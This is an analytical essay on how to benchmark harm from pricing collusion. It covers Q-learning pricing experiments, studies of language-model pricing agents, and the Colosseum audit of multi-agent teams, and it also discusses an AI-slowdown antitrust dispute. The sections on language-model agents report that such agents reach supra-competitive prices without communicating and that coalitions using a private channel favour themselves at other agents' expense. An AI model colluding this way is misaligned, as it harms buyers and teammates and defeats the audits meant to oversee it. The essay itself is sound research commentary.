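Seller $i$ earns $(p_i - 1)s_i$ per potential buyer. Suppose it raises its price very slightly. It gains a little on every customer it keeps, in proportion to its share $s_i$. It also loses customers, at a rate of $s_i(1-s_i)/0.25$ under this demand formula, and each of them was worth $p_i - 1$. At the best price the gain and the loss are equal:

$$s_i = (p_i - 1)\,\frac{s_i(1-s_i)}{0.25} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_i - 1 = \frac{0.25}{1-s_i}$$

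The share on the right depends on both prices, so the equation has no simple closed-form solution, but repeated best replies converge quickly. Starting from a price of 1.70, the successive best replies are 1.571, 1.515, 1.491 and 1.481. They settle at 1.473, where each seller has a share of 0.471 and the margin is 0.25/0.529 = 0.473, which matches the price.

A single owner of both sellers would keep the customers who switch between them, so its equation would be the same except with $1 - s_1 - s_2$ in place of $1 - s_i$. This change raises the margin from 0.473 to 0.925.

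### The collusion index

Researchers usually report where a market lies between these two outcomes. The collusion index is

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ the profit in the one-shot Nash equilibrium and $\pi^M$ the profit at the joint maximum. For a price of 1.70,

$$\Delta = \frac{0.3042 - 0.2229}{0.3375 - 0.2229} \approx 0.71$$

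The sellers have captured 71% of what they could gain by acting as one firm, but buyers have suffered only about 53% of the harm a monopoly would do to them. Buyers lose 0.207 at a price of 1.70 and would lose 0.388 at the monopoly price of 1.925. Profit flattens out as the price approaches the monopoly level, while the harm to buyers keeps growing. Going from 1.70 to 1.925 would bring each seller only another 0.033 and would cost buyers another 0.181. The index measures the sellers' success, so anyone studying harm to outsiders should also compute the buyers' surplus.

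### Sellers that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) made the index standard in this field. In its experiments, two programs repeatedly set prices in the two-seller market. The programs had no information about demand, no way to communicate and no instructions to cooperate.

Each program used Q-learning, a simple form of learning from rewards. It keeps a table with one number for every combination of a state and an action. Here the state was the pair of prices from the previous round, and the action was one of 15 equally spaced prices between 1.428 and 1.970. That makes 225 states and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate $Q(s,p)$ of the total profit, with later profits discounted, that follows from charging $p$ in state $s$. After every round the program updates the cell it has just used:

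$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',p')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the new state, $\alpha$ sets how fast new experience replaces old, and $\delta = 0.95$ is the weight on the next round's profit relative to this one's. Most of the time the program picks the price with the highest estimate. Otherwise it picks a price at random to test the result, with a probability that starts at 1 and shrinks over time.

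Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation. A session ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, which took between about 400,000 rounds and several million. The average final index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across the combinations. In the combination they examined most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

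The experimenters counted high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments made it worth each seller's while to keep the price up. Without such a scheme, the sellers may simply have failed to find the profitable price cut. To look for one, the experimenters waited until the programs had finished learning, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. In sessions where both sellers had settled at 1.70 and one was forced down to 1.58, the other cut its own price by about 10% in the next round, to around 1.53. The seller forced to cut lost about 3% of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in 98% of cases. Across all starting prices, the two sellers were usually back at their old prices within five to seven rounds.

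They also checked what happens when punishment cannot work. With $\delta$ lowered to 0.35, so that future profits hardly count, the index fell to 0.16. Programs with no memory of past prices also ended with only small gains. These controls are useful because they show that the same kind of program gets close to the Nash price when nothing else is an equilibrium.

### The case against the experiment

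In their detailed critique, *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) object to inferring collusion from an index above zero. They do not dispute that 1.473 is the competitive price.

The researchers cut the price list to two prices, 1.473 and 1.925, so that they could examine the programs' strategies. A strategy is then a choice of high or low in each of four states, so each seller has 16 possible strategies and the researchers can check all 256 pairs. They found three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, both sellers always charge the low price. In the second, both charge the high price until one deviates, and the low price forever after. In the third, each seller charges the high price if the two prices matched in the previous round and the low price if they differed. Of 1,000 simulated sessions, about 43% ended in one of the two equilibria that involve punishment, and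 about 53% ended in no equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices were not supported by a collusive equilibrium.

Den Boer and colleagues then constructed a pair of strategies that is not an equilibrium but produces the same sequence. One seller is forced to cut its price, the other cuts in response, both return to the high price, and the first cut is unprofitable. The sequence is therefore weaker evidence of a collusive equilibrium than it looks.

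Their other main complaint is that the programs take too long to settle. The programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds, but with $\delta = 0.95$, everything a seller earns after round 165 adds less than 0.1% to the discounted total it is supposed to maximise. During those first 165 rounds, the programs choose at random almost every time. Random choice from the 15 prices gives an average price of 1.699, almost the same as in the running example, and an index of 0.50. The index is lower than 0.71 because the two sellers' random prices seldom match. With price lists centred on 1.473 instead, random choice gives an index between −0.44 and −0.51. Any early gain therefore comes from the experimenters' choice of price list.

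The objection about the price list is strong for the early rounds but weak for the final values of 0.70 to 0.90. Calvano and colleagues measured those values after the random choices had almost stopped, and their short-sighted sellers scored far lower with the same list. The objection about time is harder to answer, because they concede in their 2020 paper that learning would take years even if each round lasted only a few minutes. They answer it in part by suggesting that firms could train their programs before using them. When they gave trained programs new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Den Boer and colleagues reply that this recovery still takes far longer than 165 rounds, and that a firm cannot learn what its real customers want by training in isolation.

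Buyers facing a price of 1.70 have lost 0.207 whichever side is right. The dispute matters more for predicting how long the loss will last. As Assad, Calvano and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, if the sellers have merely failed to learn to compete, a better program or an alert human could undercut them and soon end the high prices. Prices sustained by retaliation could last much longer. The critics expect that someone could build a program that colludes well and also copes with unfamiliar rivals, but they don't think Q-learning is that program.

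### Sellers run by language models

Language models do not need hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach prices above the Nash level, which removes much of the objection about time. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) recounts how Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 agents into the same two-seller market in 2024 and instructed them to maximise long-run profit. The agents reached such prices quickly and without communicating, although small changes in the wording of the instruction affected how high the prices rose.

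Lee asked what happens when the sellers run different models. Each market had four sellers with the same cost and demand parameters. The sellers ran small, cheap models from four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each at its lowest reasoning setting. He tested eleven line-ups: four with a single model, six with two sellers from each of two models, and one with a seller from every model. Each line-up played 20 runs of 200 rounds. The agents knew their cost, the number of sellers and the permitted price range (0 to 5), but not the demand formula. In each round they saw the previous 20 rounds, along with a short plan and a lesson they had written for themselves.

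The experimenter knew the demand formula, which the agents did not, and used it to compute the reference points. Repeated best replies gave a Nash price of 1.331. This is lower than the price with two sellers because each seller has a share of only 0.246, which makes the margin 0.25/(1 − 0.246). Maximising the sellers' joint profit numerically gave a monopoly price of 2.054. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds, with consumer surplus per potential buyer.

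| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash benchmark | 1.33 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0.29 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Most of the GPT sellers' markets drifted to prices so high that buyers left and profits collapsed. This gave the GPT sellers a negative index, which on its face means fiercer competition than at Nash. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, the price at which every Gemini agent opened. At that price, about 93% of potential buyers buy nothing, each seller earns less than half its Nash profit, and the index is about −0.4. Lee therefore reports prices and consumer surplus next to the index, and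 his results are a good reason to always do so.

Mixing different models in a market did not reliably lower prices. The average index was 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with Gemini tended to settle higher than their members' single-model markets, and markets with Claude but not Gemini tended to settle lower, but with 20 runs per line-up, each of these effects is uncertain. The clearest result came from the market with one seller from each model, which settled close to the Nash benchmark.

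These results all come from one prompt and the cheapest models, and the ranking of the models will probably be out of date within months. The 3.00 markets should remain a useful warning for longer, because they reflect a flaw in treating profit as a sign of competition more than a quirk of any one model's strategy.

### Where the benchmark breaks down

Laboratory researchers write the cost and demand formulas themselves. Outside the laboratory, an analyst has to estimate both, and modest errors can produce a finding of harm where there is little or none. Suppose the analyst believes the product costs 1.00 to supply, but it really costs 1.25. At a price of 1.70, the analyst would calculate a harm of 0.207, but the true Nash price is 1.693 and the true harm is 0.006. Similarly, if the parameter that measures how much tastes differ is 0.42 and the analyst uses 0.25, the true Nash price is about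 1.70, so sellers charging 1.70 are competing as the theory predicts.

Even with perfect information, the equilibrium may not be unique. The Nash price of 1.473 was not on the list of 15 prices that the Q-learning programs could choose from. The nearest were 1.466 and 1.505, and both are one-shot equilibria on that list. If the rival charges 1.505, a seller earns 0.23628 by matching it and 0.23621 by dropping to 1.466, so it matches. If the rival charges 1.466, matching is again the best reply. The harm at 1.70 is 0.213 measured from the lower equilibrium and 0.176 measured from the higher one, a gap that a finer list would narrow. Calvano and colleagues note that sellers who settle on the nearest price above Nash score about 0.12 on their index, and those on the nearest price below score about −0.02. An index of about 0.10 on such a list is therefore not evidence of cooperation.

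A more serious difficulty is that the equilibrium depends on what the sellers choose. So far they have chosen prices. Suppose that they choose quantities instead, as when each decides how much to produce, and that prices then adjust until everything is sold. A seller that expands can no longer take many customers from its rival, because the rival's quantity is fixed and its price falls to keep them. Expansion pays less, so both sellers hold back. The condition for the best quantity is

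$$p_i - 1 = 0.25\left(1 + \frac{s_i}{s_0}\right)$$

where $s_0$ is the share of potential buyers who buy nothing. The solution is a price of 1.802. (A lone seller would charge the same, because its equation has the same form, but here buyers still have both products.) Consumer surplus at this equilibrium is 0.422, so buyers who pay 1.70 are *better* off by 0.086, and the collusion index at 1.70 is about −2.2. Costs, buyers and the observed price are all the same as before. Only the assumption about what the sellers choose has changed, and it has turned a harm into a benefit.

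Prices are the natural choice variable for agents that post prices on a website, but the choice is less obvious for sellers that commit to stock or capacity first and price it afterwards. An index from an experiment where sellers choose quantities is not comparable with one from an experiment where they choose prices, even if both papers use the same formula.

The benchmark has a different problem when goods are identical. As the taste parameter shrinks to zero, every potential buyer values both products at exactly 2 and takes the cheaper one. Each seller can then win the whole market by undercutting slightly, so the Nash price falls to cost and Nash profit is zero. Joint profit is highest at a price of 2, and the index equals the price minus 1. A price of 1.473, which counted as perfectly competitive when tastes differed, now scores 0.47. Any margin gives a positive score, even one that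 sellers need to survive. If each seller has fixed costs of 0.05 per potential buyer, for rent or software, it only breaks even at a price of 1.10, yet its index is 0.10. The index ignores fixed costs because they do not affect the best price in a single round, but a seller that cannot cover them will soon go out of business.

The index averages over the sellers, so it doesn't show how the gains are divided between them. When Calvano and colleagues cut one seller's cost to 0.50 and left the other's at 1.00, the average index was 0.76, only a little below the value for equal sellers. But relative to its own Nash profit, the high-cost seller did about 27% better than its more efficient rival.

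In mixed markets of language models, the average index can hide losses as well as unequal gains. Lee found an average of −0.04 in a market with two Claude and two GPT sellers, which looks like competition. But the Claude sellers scored 0.25 and the GPT sellers −0.32, so the Claude sellers gained at their rivals' expense. They also gained at their customers' expense, since the average price was 1.55, well above the Nash price of 1.33, and consumer surplus was about 0.10 below its Nash level.

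## Price at cost and the social optimum as benchmarks

Price at cost, 1.00 in the two-seller market, is a stricter benchmark than the one-shot Nash price. Textbooks call price at cost the competitive price because competition between sellers of identical goods drives the price down to cost. It is also the social optimum if welfare means total surplus (consumer surplus plus the sellers' profits).

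To see why, let $Q$ be the share of potential buyers who buy and $W$ the total surplus, and suppose both sellers raise their price $p$ slightly. Buyers pay more on $Q$ units and sellers receive the same amount, so those two effects cancel. What remains is the margin on the sales that no longer happen:

$$\frac{dW}{dp} = -Q + Q + (p-1)\frac{dQ}{dp} = (p-1)\frac{dQ}{dp}$$

Fewer people buy at a higher price, so $dQ/dp$ is negative, and $W$ falls as the price rises above 1.00. It falls slowly at first, because the first people to drop out valued the product at barely more than it cost to supply. The table gives the changes per potential buyer relative to price at cost, calculated before rounding.

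| Price | Buyers lose | Sellers gain | Total surplus falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (one-shot Nash) | 0.460 | 0.446 | 0.015 |
| 1.700 (observed) | 0.667 | 0.608 | 0.059 |
| 1.925 (joint-profit maximum) | 0.848 | 0.675 | 0.174 |

At the one-shot Nash price, buyers are 0.460 worse off than they would be if price equaled cost, even though nobody has coordinated. The price-at-cost benchmark therefore counts ordinary market power as harm. Total surplus falls only from 1.176 to 1.161, because nearly everything the buyers lose goes to the sellers. The harm is about thirty times larger when measured by the buyers' loss alone than when measured by the fall in total surplus.

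Total surplus is a sensible measure of whether a market wastes anything, but it includes the sellers' profit, and the sellers are not outsiders. Profit does go to people, some of whom may be buyers who own shares. But by a measure that counts the taker's gain, theft does no harm, since the money only changes hands. The sellers' gain does not make up the buyers' loss unless the sellers hand some of it back.

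If profit is left out and only buyers count, price at cost is no longer the optimum, and the sellers should give the product away. That would raise consumer surplus from 1.176 to 2.173, and each seller would lose about 0.50 per potential buyer. An analyst who counts only buyers needs a further rule to stop at a price of 1.00, such as that sellers must not lose money. Sellers with fixed costs lose money even at 1.00, which eventually affects entry and investment.

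### Agents that are supposed to reach the optimum

A team of agents built to cooperate has at least not done its job well if it falls short of the best joint result, whereas nobody expects two self-interested sellers to maximise total surplus. *Colosseum* uses this as the starting point for auditing teams of language-model agents.

The paper models the team's task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each agent controls some variables, each with a finite list of possible values, and the objective $F$ is a sum of scoring functions that each depend on a few variables. In one of the test environments, agents act as software engineers, and each may claim one ticket from a shared list. The team scores points for every ticket claimed, with more for urgent ones, and loses points when a ticket suits its engineer badly or when two agents claim the same one.

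Let $x^*$ be the joint assignment with the highest score. A coalition $S$ of at least two agents is $\Delta$-collusive if its choices $\tilde{x}_S$, combined with baseline choices $\bar{x}_{-S}$ for everyone else, leave the team at least $\Delta$ short:

$$F(x^*) - F(\tilde{x}_S, \bar{x}_{-S}) \ge \Delta$$

Suppose a designer had wanted the two sellers to maximise total surplus. Total surplus falls short of its maximum by 0.059 at a price of 1.70 and by 0.015 at the Nash price. If $\Delta$ is 0.05, only the price of 1.70 meets the inequality, but if $\Delta$ is 0.01, the Nash price, which the sellers reach by competing, meets it too. The verbal definition of collusion refers to coordination by the coalition, but the inequality contains only the outcome, so the choice of $\Delta$ has to separate coordination from every other cause of a shortfall.

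They then change the benchmark by interpreting $x^*$ as the solution that the same protocol produces without collusion, since real agents aren't guaranteed to find the optimum. This can greatly change the measured harm. Suppose the best possible score is 100, an honest team reaches 80, and a team with a coalition in it reaches 78. The shortfall is 22 from the optimum but only 2 from the honest team. If the coalition's private planning instead raises the team's score to 83, the team is still 17 short of the optimum but 3 above the honest team. In the two-seller market, the same substitution would replace price at cost with the Nash price.

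The new benchmark excludes the mistakes that honest agents make anyway, which makes it better for measuring the effect of collusion. It also makes the standard depend on how well the honest agents perform. *Colosseum* uses both benchmarks. It measures the team's overall shortfall against the true optimum, which is found by brute force or known in advance, while its main experiment compares each team with one that has no secret channel.

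### What the audit found

In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents in a team a private channel and did not suggest that they use it against anyone. They measured collusion in the agents' actions using regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by changing its own action while everyone else's stayed fixed. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition. The researchers also had another language model score the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

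With the channel, the coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models. If the channel made no difference and each model were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about a third of the time. The average rise was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. The message score rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71, which excludes zero. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of 19 models. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, showed a significant rise without that instruction when they gave it 50 runs instead of 10, but they had picked it because its first result was high.

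So the private channel reliably changed how agents talked, but there is little evidence that it changed their actions. The change in talk could come from the secrecy or from the extra room the channel gave the pair to communicate, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two.

The coalition advantage is also an uncertain guide to harm. If the coalition's members choose better for themselves, their regret falls and the advantage rises, even if nobody else loses anything. The advantage can also miss harm. Suppose the coalition claims all the good tickets and another agent takes the best of what is left. That agent has no regret, because it could not have done better given what the others took, but it is worse off than it would have been with an honest team.

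### Shortfalls from incompetence

Agents can fall short of the optimum through incompetence alone. In *Colosseum*'s hospital environment, where agents schedule patients and move supplies between departments, teams with no instruction to collude still fell short by roughly 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\Delta$ set at 0.04, the audit would flag honest teams as collusive.

Coalitions that set out to enrich themselves had about the same overall shortfall as the honest teams, provided they included the agent that controls the shared supplies. They also usually ended up better off than the other agents. An auditor who looked only at the overall shortfall would therefore miss them, but would detect coalitions that tried to wreck the team's work even at their own expense. Those coalitions raised the shortfall to between 0.16 and 0.30 when they included the supplies agent.

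Colluding agents can also be incompetent. In one experiment, agents running Kimi K2 planned together but gained little. The researchers let them act first, in case the good tickets had already gone, but they still did not gain significantly. Better choices were available, and the agents did not take them. The size of the shortfall is therefore poor evidence of whether agents colluded. A better test is to rerun the task with the same models and no coalition, using enough runs to tell a real difference from luck.

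### When competition itself does damage

So far the social optimum has been stricter than the Nash benchmark, but both have favoured lower prices. When a sale affects people outside the market, one benchmark can favour a lower price while the other favours a higher one.

Suppose each unit does 0.70 of damage to people living near the factories. A sale is now worth making only if the buyer values the product at more than its cost plus the damage, so total welfare is highest at a price of 1.70. The sellers charging 1.70 are therefore at the social optimum, even though they have harmed buyers relative to the Nash benchmark. Competing sellers would charge less than the social optimum.

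Outsiders as a group, meaning buyers and neighbours, lose when the price rises from 1.473 to 1.70, even though total welfare rises by 0.007. The neighbours gain 0.052 from lower pollution, but the buyers lose 0.207, which leaves the two groups with a combined loss of 0.155. The sellers gain 0.163. Outsiders would gain overall only if each unit did more than 2.81 of damage, which is more than the product is worth to a typical buyer. Most of the price rise is a payment to the sellers, so fixing prices is a very expensive way to reduce pollution.

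An agreement to make the product cleaner is more likely to benefit outsiders overall. Suppose a new process costs 0.10 more per unit and prevents 0.30 of damage, and that buyers don't care which process a seller uses. A seller that switches alone sees its profit fall from 0.223 to 0.189, while its rival's rises to 0.251. Neither switches, which is the usual argument for letting firms agree on environmental standards. If both switch and then compete on price as before, the price rises to 1.563. Buyers lose 0.084 and the neighbours gain 0.283, so outsiders are better off overall, even though buyers are worse off than under the Nash benchmark.

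But each seller then earns 0.213, less than the 0.223 it earned when neither was clean. Left to themselves, the two would rather agree not to switch. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, recalls a similar case in which the EU fined carmakers that had agreed not to go beyond the legal emissions requirements.

Schinkel and Spiegel reached a similar conclusion in 2017, in *Can Collusion Promote Sustainable Consumption and Production?*. In their model, buyers value sustainable products, and firms invest in sustainability before they compete on output or price. If the firms coordinate their investments, they invest less and consumers lose, because firms invest partly to win customers from each other. If they instead coordinate output or prices, each customer becomes more profitable, so they invest more to attract customers. Consumers may also gain, provided the products are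 close substitutes and investment is fairly cheap. This is a good reason to distrust voluntary green agreements where buyers would pay for cleaner products. It is a weaker objection where buyers are indifferent, as in the example above, because competition was not producing any investment there.

### Agreements to slow down AI

In September 2026, the same conflict arose over how fast companies should develop AI. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay calling for developers to slow down together until safety work could catch up. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the legal risks by the law firm Holland & Knight, his main reasons were that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors and that the Hugging Face incident had shown existing safeguards to be inadequate. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind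 responded favourably the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued. As Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they argue that progress slower than "competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers by making their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, so their benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, applied to speed instead of price. The outsiders they count are the subscribers.

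Supporters of a slowdown reply that the competitive pace is itself the danger. In July, senior employees of several developers signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. On this account, a developer that slows down alone is like the seller with the cleaner process. It loses business to its rivals, and much of the risk remains. A benchmark that counts only subscribers also leaves out most of the people at risk.

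For outsiders as a whole, a slowdown is worth having if

$$\text{reduction in the chance of disaster} \times \text{loss in a disaster} > \text{value lost through delay}$$

Suppose a delay costs users 1 billion dollars and a disaster would cost 10 trillion. The delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least one in ten thousand, but people disagree about the inputs to this calculation. President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, and if he is right, a slowdown would have almost no benefit. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers even Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". Two people with those beliefs cannot use the social optimum as a common benchmark, because they disagree about what it is.

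American antitrust law mostly avoids the problem by taking competition as the benchmark. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because it prevented cheap and unsafe engineering. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether AI developers need an exemption to coordinate a slowdown. One replied that the engineers' case might prevent safety benefits from offsetting competitive harm, and that agencies lack the expertise to weigh the two. The most common answer was that developers should get agency guidance but no exemption. Loupia reports one way around the engineers' case, which is to argue that preventing a catastrophe raises output in the long run. Safety would then count as a benefit to competition, but a court would still need an estimate of the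 risk.

Like the carmakers, developers could also profit from agreeing to a slowdown even if it made nobody safer, because it would save them money on something their customers want. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

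Anthropic's behaviour since then is some evidence against the suspicion. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company delayed the main training run for its next flagship model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals, although smaller-scale research continued. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for binding rules, which would make an agreement between competitors unnecessary. His suggestions included independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model to build the next one (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and small ones can't. If he is right, small developers are among the outsiders who lose.

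Congress had not passed such a law by the start of December. On 3 December, White House officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set for appointing outside auditors and introducing internal controls. None of those milestones limits the pace of development, and the accord gives the companies no antitrust exemption for agreeing on such a limit.

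## Repeated play and the many equilibria that could count as competitive

The one-shot Nash price of 1.473 is the equilibrium when sellers meet only once. Most sellers meet again the next day, so a seller considering a price cut has to think about what its rival will charge afterwards. This makes many other prices equilibria too, including 1.70. An analyst who uses "what competing sellers would have charged" as the benchmark therefore has to decide which equilibrium counts as competitive.

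### The folk theorem in the two-seller market

The result that patient players can sustain many outcomes is called the folk theorem, because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. James Friedman proved a version in 1971, showing that players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the one-shot equilibrium does. They can do this by agreeing, or just expecting, that after any deviation everyone will play the one-shot equilibrium from then on.

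Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.925 and earn 0.3375 each. A seller that undercuts does best at 1.662, which earns it 0.4117 for one round. From then on both charge 1.473 and earn 0.2229. Undercutting does not pay if the discount factor $\delta$ (the weight on the next round's profit) satisfies

$$\frac{0.3375}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 0.4117 + \frac{\delta \times 0.2229}{1-\delta} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{0.4117-0.3375}{0.4117-0.2229} \approx 0.39$$

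The same calculation works for other prices.

| Price both charge | Profit per seller | Best undercut | Profit from undercutting | Lowest discount factor that sustains the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.700 | 0.304 | 1.571 | 0.321 | 0.17 |
| 1.925 | 0.337 | 1.662 | 0.412 | 0.39 |
| 2.200 | 0.284 | 1.739 | 0.489 | 0.77 |

Sufficiently patient sellers can sustain any price between 1.473 and about 2.35 in this way. At 2.35, so few people buy that each seller earns only its Nash profit.

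These thresholds are low. If sellers reprice daily and discount the future only because of a 5% annual interest rate, $\delta$ is about 0.9999. The scheme is more likely to fail because a seller cannot see its rival's price cuts or expects to leave the market soon.

Calvano and colleagues found a low collusion index when they lowered $\delta$ to 0.35, but the thresholds imply that sellers with that discount factor can still, in theory, sustain prices up to about 1.88. The programs evidently failed to find those equilibria even though they exist.

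A threat supports an equilibrium only if carrying it out is in the punisher's interest. The threat to return to 1.473 is credible because 1.473 is the best reply to itself. In practice, pricing programs may keep prices high without credible threats. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, report no evidence of such threats among the pairs of programs they trained in a market of this form, even though many of those pairs kept prices high.

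### Equilibria below the one-shot price

In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended the folk theorem to outcomes worse for the players than the one-shot equilibrium. The lower limit is the payoff a player can secure for itself when the others try to minimize it. Patient sellers in the two-seller market can therefore also get stuck at prices below 1.473.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.20 and earn 0.098 each, less than half their Nash profit. Either could earn 0.121 by raising its price to 1.371, but the threat of punishment deters them. If either seller charges anything other than 1.20, both charge 1.00 in the next round and earn nothing, then go back to 1.20. If either departs from the punishment, the punishment starts again.

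Raising the price from 1.20 gains a seller 0.023 once and costs it 0.098 in the next round, so it does not pay if the discount factor $\delta$ is above 0.24. Deviating during the punishment gains more. A seller whose rival charges 1.00 can earn 0.069 by charging 1.319, but the punishment then lasts another round, in which the seller earns zero instead of 0.098. That does not pay if $\delta$ is above 0.069/0.098, or about 0.70. Sellers with a $\delta$ of 0.95 would therefore have no reason to leave 1.20.

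If sellers are more patient and punishments are harsher, prices can get even closer to cost. They cannot reach it, because a seller can always earn a little from customers who strongly prefer its product, as long as its rival's price has some floor.

This is a problem for Foxabbott and colleagues' strong definition of collusion, which requires both the observed outcome and the baseline to be equilibria. If the baseline is the equilibrium at 1.20, two sellers who charge 1.473 in every round, each considering only that round's profit, earn 0.223 instead of 0.098, and buyers' surplus falls from 0.978 to 0.715. The definition therefore classifies ordinary one-shot competition as strongly collusive under this baseline.

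### Choosing among the equilibria

The usual competitive benchmark is the one-shot equilibrium, repeated in every round. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, writes that economists are unambiguous that competitive prices come from an equilibrium of the stage game (the single round that the sellers repeat), and that all other equilibria of the repeated game are non-competitive, whether or not threats support them. Whether all of these other equilibria are also collusion is a separate dispute. On this view, a seller that plans its prices around its rival's future reactions is doing what a regulator should want to prevent.

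The argument for using the repeated one-shot equilibrium as the benchmark is that it is an equilibrium at any discount factor and doesn't require sellers to remember past prices. An analyst can compute it from costs and demand without guessing how patient the sellers are. In the two-seller market it is also unique, so it gives only one figure, 0.207, for the loss to buyers who pay 1.70.

The case against using the one-shot equilibrium as the benchmark is that planning ahead is ordinary self-interest. If two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road match each other's price cuts within the hour, an owner who notices this will stop cutting prices without any agreement with the rival. To price at the one-shot level, the owner would have to ignore how quickly the rival matches each cut.

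American law largely accepts this self-interest argument but does not approve of the result. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, quote a 1988 appeals court decision, *Clamp-All*, on why high prices that rivals reach without an agreement are lawful. The court called such pricing undesirable but thought it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy". In calling the price undesirable, the court was comparing it with some lower price. The argument is therefore a good reason not to punish the owner, but it does not show that the owner's customers have lost nothing.

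An analyst could instead choose the equilibrium that is best for buyers. This benchmark has some appeal for measuring harm to outsiders because it is the best deal buyers could have had from sellers who never act against their own interests. Compared with that equilibrium, where the price is 1.20, buyers who pay 1.70 have lost 0.470.

But the sellers have no reason to maintain that equilibrium, since they would have to punish each other for raising prices to preserve an arrangement they both dislike. The benchmark also depends on the discount factor, which outsiders cannot observe. The scheme with a price of 1.20 works when the discount factor is 0.95 but fails when it is 0.60. As sellers become more patient, the best equilibrium for buyers approaches price at cost, so an analyst who wants a benchmark that strict might as well use price at cost directly.

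Finally, the analyst could use the equilibrium the sellers would actually have reached, given how they learn. This benchmark is the most realistic of the three, but it also most easily excludes harm by definition, because if the sellers would have learned to charge high prices, those prices count as competitive.

### Which equilibrium does learning select?

In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) study a learning rule for which they can prove where the players end up. The players hold beliefs about each other and revise them in long blocks of rounds called epochs.

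1. Each firm starts the epoch with a belief about its rivals' policies, which covers how likely they are to take each action in each situation. It plays a nearly best response to that belief, with a little randomness, and sticks to it for the whole epoch.
2. At the end of the epoch, each firm decides at random whether to test its belief. The test compares the belief with what the firm observed, which may be a noisy signal of what its rivals did.
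3. If the belief fails the test, the firm draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the firm usually keeps it, but sometimes explores by drawing a new one anyway.
4. The firm switches to a nearly best response to whatever it now believes.

The important detail is how often a firm explores. A firm whose belief has passed the test explores with probability

$$\xi^{f(V)}$$

where $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1, $V$ is the discounted total profit the firm expects, and $f$ is an increasing function that the designer chooses. Firms that expect to do well rarely explore.

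In the two-seller market with $\delta = 0.95$, $\xi = 0.1$ and $f(V) = V$, a seller that expects to earn the Nash profit forever has a $V$ of 4.46, so under this rule it explores after about one in 29,000 of the tests its belief passes. A seller that expects the monopoly profit has a $V$ of 6.75 and explores after about one in 5.6 million. The sellers therefore leave the Nash outcome about 200 times as readily as the monopoly outcome, and the ratio grows without limit as $\xi$ shrinks.

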